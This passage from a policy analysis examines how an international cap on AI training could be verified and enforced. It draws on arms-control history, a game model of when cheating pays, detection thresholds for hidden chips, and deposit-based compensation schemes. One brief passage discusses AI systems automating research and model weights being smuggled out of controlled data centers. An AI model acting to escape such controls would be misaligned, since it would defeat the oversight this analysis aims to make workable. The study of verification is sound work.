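Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, and the dilemma was most severe in Iraq. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War, so American intelligence could not establish on its own that Iraq had disarmed afterwards. Inspectors could have, but only with access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

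Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened if inspections had posed no threat to the regime. This is a bold claim, because the decision to invade had several causes. Iraq also planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent.

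Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and foreign spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore included no inspections. A state could quickly turn conscripts and civilian factories to military use, so limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors.

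The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, so they knew that such inspections could work. Britain still refused to be inspected itself. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

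The CIA warned in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. In 1964, talks failed on a missile freeze that would have required inspectors in weapons plants. The SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded without inspectors by limiting silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles inside them.

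The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could not count reliably. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American plants. Under the final treaty, each country stationed monitors at the exits of a single production plant in the other.

The Soviet plant made both a banned missile and a permitted one, which had identical first stages. American engineers devised an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister, so monitors could tell the two apart without seeing how the permitted missile worked. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the armed forces but hardly affect the balance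 of power.

The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the stakes were high. But three chosen periods can't establish how often fear of exposure, rather than something else, prevents a deal.

### Technologies with civilian and military uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why the dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses. The paper sorts 24 such technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, inspections are more likely to reveal unrelated secrets.

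| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone", and their main example is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but had trouble proving that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal too much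 about other American systems.

Nuclear plants also look much the same whether their product is for power stations or for bombs. States accept inspectors there because the inspectors learn little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but did not raise any wider military risk.

The two studies explain SALT I differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to distinguish from civilian space launchers, because missiles had moved into silos while the launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The explanations are compatible, since satellites had to be good enough to detect the difference. For AI, the first suggests better sensors, and the second suggests making data centers easier to tell apart.

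Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems will differ mainly in their code, and both will be everywhere. They suggest that states regulate conduct instead, as the Shenzhen understanding on military AI does. But other states can then respond only after the harm is done.

This forecast applies less well to a training cap. AI is not among the 24 technologies, and the study leaves out components such as microprocessors, which a cap would count. If the cap covers all large training runs, inspectors also don't have to distinguish military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have been easy to check but might have done too much economic damage. A training cap also makes civilians give up the benefits of larger models. Inspections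 could still reveal secrets, since one data center may serve companies, spies and soldiers.

### Adding a security cost

Gan mentions this danger but leaves it out of the game. A simple way to include it is to subtract a security cost, k, for the harm a state expects from what inspectors learn. Nobody has measured k, so the result is only an illustration. A state now joins if

C − 27m − k ≥ R.

Deterrence still requires 0.032 findings per month. This reduces the original gain of 1.5 by 0.86, leaving 0.64. The treaty fails if k is larger than 0.64.

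| Security cost (k) | Most monitoring a state would accept, in findings per month | Resulting chance of finding a breach in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 49% |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 0.033 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.026 | 27% |

The last row falls short of the 32% needed for deterrence. A security cost of 0.64 is about as bad for a state as a 24% chance that what inspectors learn will lead to an attack in which it loses everything. Either state can refuse the treaty, so whether a treaty is possible depends on the state with more to hide.

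The limit of 0.64 depends heavily on the price of monitoring. If Coe and Vaynman are right that budgets hardly matter, almost the whole gain is available to offset the loss of security, and the treaty could hold with a k of nearly 1.5. But a fixed k understates the problem in two ways. First, more intrusive monitoring usually reveals more, so k would rise with m. Second, whatever one side loses through exposure, the other may gain, which could tempt it to attack, and subtracting k from the first state's payoff does not capture this.

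### What researchers judge feasible

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements tries, in effect, to lower k for data centers, as the X-ray scanner did for missiles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concludes that if governments prepare, the foreseeable problems could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Governments would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and they would need to start with an incomplete system that they could extend quickly once the political will existed.

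The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines one such scheme. States would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build another data center, checked by both sides, to run tests on confidential data without revealing it. The report is much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, but a training cap would not require such rules. No scheme could rely on developers' own reports alone. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that these reports do not replace external oversight, and it lists whistleblower protection alongside technical tools.

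Interest in verification has grown in 2026. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* in the newsletter Amodo. In November, a joint team of Chinese and Western researchers set out three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They find that some methods are more mature than others. Arrangements that both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussions with public authorities and industry.

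Some of the tools for monitoring without exposing secrets already exist. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's data or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a proof protects only the secrets inside the computation, and a data center's power use, number of chips and location can also be revealing.

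*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the most skeptical recent assessment. It considers a US-China agreement to declare and monitor every training run above a set size, which is weaker than a cap because it lets development continue. Daley thinks training is reasonable to monitor for now, partly because a large run leaves evidence before the model is finished. But the records that show a run's size could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and how a leading laboratory organizes its work.

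Daley's remedy is "filterability". Monitoring should separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six narrow tasks. Whether this would work against a hostile state's intelligence services is still conjecture.

Better technology may even make agreement harder. The AI tools that help a monitor spot a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, and a rival could store those records and apply better tools to them later. A state that fears this will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more insistent on seeing everything. In the extended version of Gan's game, such progress would lower the price of monitoring but raise k, and the net effect could go either way.

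Governments must also agree on how much monitoring is enough, and they have rarely settled that by calculation. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. A training cap designed to Gan's minimum would be easy to attack in such a debate, because opponents could truthfully say that most breaches would succeed. The planned US-China talks face this difficulty too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that concerns about access and verification will make any discussion of AI safety fragile.

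Daley recommends that the two countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban, and Daley argues that the countries will not have that long for AI.

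## Why the same terms weaken as computing power grows

In the running example, inspectors need about a one-in-three chance of finding a breach in time. If inspections provide that chance when a pause begins, the same inspections provide a lower chance each month afterwards, because both countries keep adding chips. A secret program that begins later starts with more computing power, so it catches up sooner and leaves inspectors less time to find it. Gan calls this the agreement clock, and with the example's numbers, the two states stop cooperating after 18.9 months.

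### How the clock works

The response window comes from a model of how two countries progress. The follower starts six months behind and advances both through its own research and by borrowing the leader's ideas. Borrowed ideas close about 11% of the remaining gap each month and at first supply 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to borrow, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

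While both countries keep the pause, the gap between their best systems stays the same, but the number of chips grows. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months and that the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, so the follower could do research twice as fast after a year. The last column of this table shows later breaches under the inspections of month 0.

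| Month in which the secret program starts | Months it needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperating | Chance of timely detection with month 0's inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 17% |

Neither state will pay for monitoring that yields more than 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, monitoring deters a breach only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breach at month 24, but neither state would pay for the monitoring required.

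A treaty with a fixed deadline for detecting breaches would not account for this. Suppose it required inspectors to find any breach within a year, which is adequate at the start. If a follower cheated at month 12 and inspectors discovered it ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

The example assumes a pause of 36 months, and a shorter one would avoid much of the trouble. A state gains little by cheating near the end of a pause if the leader is due to resume training before the cheating state can catch up. By this reasoning, a pause of about 25 months could hold throughout, because a breach after month 18.9 would come too late to overtake the leader.

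The political scientist Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes the general problem. Two states may both prefer a settlement to a war and still fight if power is about to shift quickly from one to the other. The rising state cannot bind itself to keep the settlement once it is stronger, so the declining state has a reason to fight while it still can. A follower's promise to comply at month 24 has the same weakness, and a leader that foresees this may restart its program early.

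Gan points out that a cap hides the shift in power. An inspector comparing the two countries' best systems would find the same lead at month 24 as at month 0. The leader could also cheat faster than before, so the growth in chips favors whichever state breaches the treaty first. More frequent inspections, or payments that rise over time, could offset the added temptation to cheat if the parties wrote them into the treaty at the start.

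### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the last month of cooperation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
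| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never holds |
| Leader expects 55% of the control from a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If it costs half as much, cooperation lasts until the remaining pause is too short for a breach to succeed. Delay does harm because each month the leader spends restarting leaves one month less to respond.

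Rivals with similar computing power have less time to respond. As the follower catches up, it runs out of ideas to borrow, but its own research continues and speeds up with every new chip. A follower with the leader's computing power would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That much monitoring is too expensive at the baseline price. At half the price, a window of 3.45 months is enough, so an agreement could at least begin.

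If the countries are also equally capable, a secret program puts the cheater ahead immediately. A cap can then work only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation holds until month 12.4 if a state needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it never starts if the state needs only six.

Matched safety research lengthens cooperation because it makes the pause itself safer. In the model of progress, it cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the running example's 10%. C rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so a cheat has more to lose and both states have more to spend on inspections, and the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months. Because the cut comes from a model with different assumptions, the extra 6.6 months of cooperation show only the rough size of the effect. Checking the safety research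 would also add to the cost of monitoring, and the benefit disappears if that cost rises by more than 27%.

### Why a treaty may have an opening date

The model of progress uses risk estimates from an AI Futures Project scenario in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, much more often than in the running example. With that figure in Gan's payoff formulas, a race is worth −0.2 and waiting is worth at least zero, so a state that discovered a breach would do better to wait. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

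Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less deadly. After 6.1 months, restarting becomes the better choice, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the cap would need support from penalties that do not involve racing.

A lower risk of catastrophe does not solve the problem, because it makes avoiding the race worth less. If the risk is 28%, the threat to restart the race is credible from the first day, but the states stop paying for monitoring after 0.1 months at the baseline price and after 5.3 months at half that price. A pause can therefore enforce itself only if the race is dangerous enough that the states will pay to avoid it, but safe enough that the threat to restart it is credible.

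### How the inputs compare with the data

Computing power has recently grown more slowly than Gan's model assumes. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in November that the total capacity of all chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives nearly the same doubling time. Refitting the model to a nine-month doubling, with the other targets unchanged, moves the last date from month 18.9 to about month 27.

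Other measures put the doubling time closer to six months. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which means it doubled about every six months. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. The agent measure may be the better guide if agents do most of the research in a secret program, and using it would bring the last date forward by little more than a month.

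None of these figures describes growth under a treaty. Buyers might want fewer chips if they could not train larger models, and a treaty could limit production directly. Inspectors would also watch the declared chips, so a secret program might have to use only hidden ones. If few new chips escaped registration, the hidden stock would hardly grow and the treaty's terms would weaken more slowly.

The assumptions about the follower are less reassuring, because they set its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so China has roughly 14% as much as the United States. In Gan's comparison of more equal rivals, cooperation lasts until month 8.0 if the follower's research matches about 7% of the leader's computing power, and only until month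 2.5 at about 18%. National totals include chips that serve ordinary customers, so they overstate what a secret program could use. Even so, if China has 14%, the example fits it much less well than the 18.9-month figure suggests.

The six-month lag is plausible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put openly available models, the best of which are Chinese, four months behind the closed frontier. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag for cyber capabilities alone at six to seven months.

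Several results depend on how the game is structured, whatever the inputs. Gan keeps the illustrative payoffs fixed as the pause goes on and solves each review period separately, so a state never considers whether the treaty will be renewed or is about to fail. In the model, the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the last date can fall to month 12.4.

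The most questionable assumption is that a state loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower overtakes it, but the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. How soon the follower overtakes therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a state could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

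### Better algorithms and smaller hiding places

Better algorithms weaken a cap too, because a dangerous system then needs fewer chips, which a state can hide in a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine the size at which each method of enforcement stops working, which they call its enforcement breaking point. They find that searches for hidden chips fail first, and that inspectors can keep watching declared chips and tracking new ones even when the relevant amounts become small.

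Their unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The last column below adds how long each site would take to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chip speed used earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of that size | 2.3 days |
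| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 7.6 months |

One image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in a test and missed all four below it. Electricity records also make small sites hard to identify, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest site. The 10,000 figure rests mainly on that one classifier, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a state that tried to hide its chips might be able to conceal larger ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

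The ceiling in the strictest drafts is already too low for satellites to enforce. A site of 1,000 chips could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month without standing out from the air. Enforcement therefore depends on an accurate count of chips. New chips are easier to count than existing ones because so few companies can make them. Records trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer search.

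The speed of algorithmic progress determines how long larger hidden projects remain detectable. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for training to a third each year, a system that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. The true rate is uncertain. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but training requirements may fall at a different rate.

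Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training for this reason. Plan A also tries to slow research into algorithms, but it requires findings to be public, which divided readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement. One argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, so the treaty should punish them for sharing results. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which the treaty would control. A third objection is that even if only Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm, each could run it on hidden chips without the other finding out.

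### Plan A's ten years

Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that Plan A's hidden project, using the 1.5% of a country's chips that inspectors miss, would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

This seems to contradict Gan, whose follower does research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow and still catches up in a year. The results differ mostly because Gan's follower only has to close a six-month gap and borrows most of what it needs, whereas Plan A's hidden project has to reach superintelligence largely by itself. The ten years therefore depend on keeping new ideas from reaching the hidden project, and on a lead of a few months not being decisive.

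Smuggling figures give a rough check on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. A hidden project of the size Plan A assumes could therefore consist entirely of chips that had already evaded American export controls. Inspectors with access to both countries' records would find some of these, and the chips would be old by the 2030s. Still, an estimate that inspectors can find 98.5% of chips looks optimistic when one side has experience hiding them.

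The estimate may also fail to hold if AI systems take over AI research. Forethought, a research organization, argues that the first systems able to do all of this work might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed number of chips. Limited computing power for experiments and the time needed for each training run could prevent this, though Forethought finds plausible ways around both. Plan A would pause AI development at the level of top human experts, where this danger is greatest. A cheating state that smuggled out a copy of a paused model could run the equivalent of thousands of expert researchers on its hidden chips. The plan is meant to prevent this by keeping the models in data centers whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

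### Rising and frozen ceilings

Under a frozen ceiling, the gap between what the chips could do and what the treaty allows widens every month. A rising ceiling lets states legally use some of that spare capacity and makes the leader harder to overtake. In Gan's model, a leader stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. This takes less than 1% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. More equal rivals would have to move faster. A leader advancing at only the minimum pace would still see its lead shrink, leaving less time to respond.

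A rising ceiling therefore leaves a state less to gain from cheating to get ahead of its rival. It leaves more to gain from cheating to reach a fixed goal such as superintelligence, because the treaty brings the state closer to that goal every year. The same formulas can illustrate the difference for two equal countries, one of which secretly runs a full-speed program toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In one case, the ceiling stays at the level of AI that can automate machine learning engineering. In the other, it rises steadily and has covered half the distance to the secret program's goal by month 24.

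| Month of the breach | Months to the goal under a frozen ceiling | Months to the goal under a rising ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Better models speed up the research that leads to the next ones, so progress is much the fastest in the last stretch before AI reaches a decisive level. A secret program would rarely have a country's full research effort behind it, so it would take longer, but the later stages would still go faster than the earlier ones. Raising the treaty's cap therefore reduces the temptation to cheat only while the cap remains far below the decisive level.

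Plan A lets the ceiling rise and then freezes it at about the point where cheating is most tempting. Its second pause is to last five years, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the running example. The plan relies on detection of secret projects being much better by then.

Limiting the supply of chips would slow the growth in computing power that lets later programs catch up faster. If neither country could add computing power, a program that started in month 24 would take as long to catch up as one that started in month 0. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred this version of Plan A, with severe limits on chips and fewer on research, and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years. Such limits should be possible to enforce, since Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty could halt chip production altogether. But they would also deprive hospitals, companies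 and consumers of computing power for uses unrelated to training, and the algorithms run on existing chips would keep improving.

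## Designing a compensation schedule

In Gan's game, cooperation ends at month 18.9 because inspections become too expensive, although both states would still prefer a pause to a race. Money can make up for weaker inspections. If a state would lose a deposit when inspectors catch it cheating, a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it. A compensation schedule sets how large such sums are, when states receive them and what they must do to keep them. Gan's model has no such payments, so the calculations below add them to the running example. The results, like the payoffs, are illustrative.

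### Paying a state to join and paying it to comply

A payment for signing can bring a state into the treaty, but it gives the state no incentive to comply afterwards. The state keeps the money whether it complies or cheats, so the payment, like the cost of monitoring, doesn't affect which choice is better for it.

The leader described earlier, which expects 60% of the control from a race and sees no extra danger in racing, would gain 0.24 from a cap that lets its rival draw level. It must pay 0.86 for inspections, so it would need a signing payment of 0.62. It would still cheat after signing, because it estimates that an unanswered breach is worth 3.7. Only an 83% chance of timely detection would deter it, and the inspections provide 32%.

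If the payer held back the 0.62 until the end of the pause, the same money would encourage the leader to join and discourage it from cheating, because the payer would withhold the money if inspectors caught the leader cheating. But 0.62 would be too little to deter this leader. With a 32% chance of detection, the payer would have to hold back 2.33.

### How large the stake must be

Suppose that a state has a forfeitable stake worth F. It keeps the stake if it complies. If inspectors find a breach in time, it loses the stake and its rival restarts the race. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

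C ≥ D × (R − F) + (1 − D) × T,

which rearranges to

F ≥ (T − C)/D − (T − R) = 0.7/D − 2.2.

| Chance of timely detection (D) | Stake needed (F) |
|---|---|
| 32% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 11.8 |

The formula is the same whether the state has deposited its own money or someone else has set money aside for it. But money from someone else leaves the state richer, and so also rewards it for joining the treaty, whereas a deposit only gives the state its own money back.

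Stakes can replace some detection but not most of it. With a stake of 1.3, each state could cut its spending on inspections at the start of the pause from 0.86 to 0.50. With a 10% chance of detection, the stake would have to be 4.8, which is more than a paused state has, since its survival and its half of the control are together worth only 3.

### Why the stake must grow

Chips accumulate during a pause, which shortens the response window and so lowers the chance of detection. If inspections stay at their month-0 level, the stake has to grow to compensate. The last column shows a fund that starts empty and grows by 0.07 a month. The recipient gets the fund only if it complies to the end.

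| Month of the breach | Chance of timely detection | Stake needed | Money in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 28% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 24% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 18 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 24 | 17% | 1.98 | 1.68 |

The fund is just large enough at month 18 but too small at month 24. The required stake rises by 0.31 in the first six months and by 0.73 in the six months before month 24, so equal contributions eventually fall behind. Contributions of 0.083 a month would be enough at month 24, but a longer pause would need contributions that increase over time. The figures depend on invented payoffs, but the stake must grow whenever the chance of detection falls.

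A large enough deposit would let the pause last beyond month 18.9. Inspections would still cost each state 0.86, but a state that expected to get its deposit back would value the pause at 1.64, compared with 1.0 for a race.

Ordinary monthly payments, with nothing held back, have the opposite pattern. A state that receives 0.07 a month during a 36-month pause has 2.52 still to come at the start, when it needs no extra deterrent. By month 24 it has only 0.84 to come, less than half of what is needed to deter a breach. Holding the money back corrects this, and a state that also trusts the payer to make the remaining contributions would risk losing the full 2.52 at every date, which is enough to deter a breach at month 24. The shortfall in the table therefore matters only if the recipient doubts that the payer will make the later contributions.

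A stake also has an advantage over the threat to race, because a restart works only if it comes in time, while the holder of a deposit can confiscate it whenever inspectors find the breach. If L is the chance that they find it at any point before the pause ends, the stake needs to be only (0.7 − 2.2D)/L. For a breach in month 24 of a 36-month pause, D is 17% and L is 32%, which lowers the stake from 1.98 to 1.04. The fund would cover that if a cheat with the upper hand could not seize the money.

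A deposit can deter a breach even when no state would respond to it by restarting the race. If control is worth 2.4 instead of 4, the threat to restart is not credible, but a cheater gains only 0.14. If inspectors have a 32% chance of ever finding the breach, a deposit of 0.44 removes the incentive to cheat. Deposits could therefore support a cap in its early months, when a race may be too deadly for anyone to believe the threat of a restart.

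### The limit of payments between rivals

The simplest source of the money would be the other party to the treaty. Suppose that one state pays the other an amount p, which it stops paying if inspectors find a breach by either side. The recipient now has more to lose, and complies if

D ≥ 0.7/(2.2 + p).

The payer has less to lose. If inspectors catch it cheating, the race that follows at least ends its payments, so it complies only if

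D ≥ 0.7/(2.2 − p).

| Payment (p) | Detection needed to deter the recipient | Detection needed to deter the payer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 100% |

A payment of 1.5 uses up the payer's whole gain from avoiding a race, but the treaty would fail at a much smaller payment. If both states face the same inspections, those inspections must be good enough to deter the payer, which also has to help fund them. At Gan's price for monitoring, the payer would rather race once the payment p exceeds about 0.4.

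A payment between identical rivals, then, only makes the cap harder to enforce, but one between unequal rivals can help by moving some of the gain from the state with less reason to cheat to the state with more. At best it evens out their incentives, so the detection needed never falls below the two states' combined temptation to cheat divided by their combined loss from a timely response.

### Who would pay whom

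The United States is currently the leader. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Whether the leader should pay or receive compensation depends on how the cap affects its lead.

Suppose again that the leader expects to get 60% of the control from a race, but now with the running example's risks. If the cap lets the follower catch up, the leader gives up more than the follower by joining. Deterring the leader from cheating takes a 36% chance of detection, compared with 29% for the follower. If the follower pays the leader 0.24, the required chance becomes 32% for both. Such a payment is one answer to the objection that Plan A gives China too much, since China could pay for some of what it gained.

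If the cap instead freezes the lead, the follower is more tempted to cheat than the leader. Deterring the follower takes a 43% chance of detection, compared with 17% for the leader. Gan's model assumes this kind of cap, and cooperation under it lasts only until month 2.9. A payment of just 0.12 from the leader to the follower would extend cooperation to about month 8. A larger payment would deter the follower better but leave the leader unwilling to pay for enough inspections.

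For the first case, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer concessions to a leader that had no interest in an equal agreement. By their numbers, a small concession might be enough. A leader with an 80% chance of winning a race would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it gets from the treaty. A concession worth 0.08 would close the gap, and the laggard would still do much better than the 0.27 it could expect from a race.

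The concession could be political. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a guarantee that preserves the balance of power, which usually requires the leader to hold back or share its technology, from a guarantee that the leader will not use its technology to threaten others. They expect leaders to strongly prefer the second and laggards to want the first while they still have bargaining power. A laggard could accept the weaker guarantee in exchange for the leader signing the treaty, but it might later be too far behind to enforce the promise.

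Most work on sharing the benefits of AI is about countries other than the two rivals. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, start from the risk that AI development will exclude billions of people, especially in poorer countries. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, come closer to the problem of a cap, arguing that a leading state could share money and useful technology with states behind it so that they would lose less by staying out of a race. They also consider a dominant United States offering its competitors limited benefits as reassurance, but expect this to be politically harder and riskier for security. In most of their proposals the leader pays, which fits a cap that freezes its lead.

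Any payment that depends on how well a state would do in a race gives that state a reason to prepare for one. If the leader in the first case built enough data centers to raise its expected share of control from 60% to 70%, the payment that evens out the incentives would double, from 0.24 to 0.48. Negotiators could base the payment on the chips each country had at a date before talks became likely, and refuse to renegotiate it. Paying states per declared chip would encourage them to reveal hidden chips, but it would also reward them for buying more before the count.

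### Who could hold the deposits

Deposits avoid the problem of the payer because each state puts up its own money. If both deposit 0.5 with a neutral party, a 26% chance of detection deters both from cheating, whereas a payment of 0.5 from one to the other raises the required chance to 41%.

Finding a holder for the deposits is difficult. Each state must believe that the holder will return its deposit if it complies and confiscate its rival's if the rival cheats. Each would therefore prefer to have its own deposit held by a friendly party and its rival's by a party unfriendly to the rival.

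A neutral bank has done something similar for two hostile states. The 1981 settlement that freed the American hostages in Iran put $1 billion of Iranian assets into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. The account paid awards to Americans who won claims against Iran before a tribunal in The Hague, which had three members from each country and three from elsewhere. Iran had promised to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. In the 1990s Iran let the balance stay below that level, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that it had broken its promise. The bank could keep the money safe, but nobody could make Iran add more. A stake that has to grow every month would have the same weakness, so it might be wiser to collect more than necessary at the start.

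Neutral holders have also become harder to find. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, much of it at a securities depository in Belgium, and Switzerland joined them. China might fear that a European holder would freeze its deposit in a crisis unrelated to AI, such as one over Taiwan. The United States would have similar doubts about a holder that depended on trade with China. Dividing each deposit among several holders would limit the damage if one of them took sides.

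China has in one respect already made a deposit, because its state institutions own hundreds of billions of dollars of American government bonds that Washington could freeze. The American government has no assets on that scale that China could freeze, so the deposit can secure only China's compliance. The bonds are also not pledged under any treaty, and China can reduce the deposit by selling them.

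### Delayed payment and broken promises

Economists worked out the logic of such stakes for employees. In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how a government could stop police officers from taking bribes. They proposed that officers hand over a bond when they start the job, earn the interest on it as extra salary, and get its value back as a pension if they retire with a clean record. An officer stays honest if the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss is at least the chance of escaping times the gain. The stake formula has the same structure. In the running example it can also take the form

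D × (F + 1.5) ≥ (1 − D) × 0.7,
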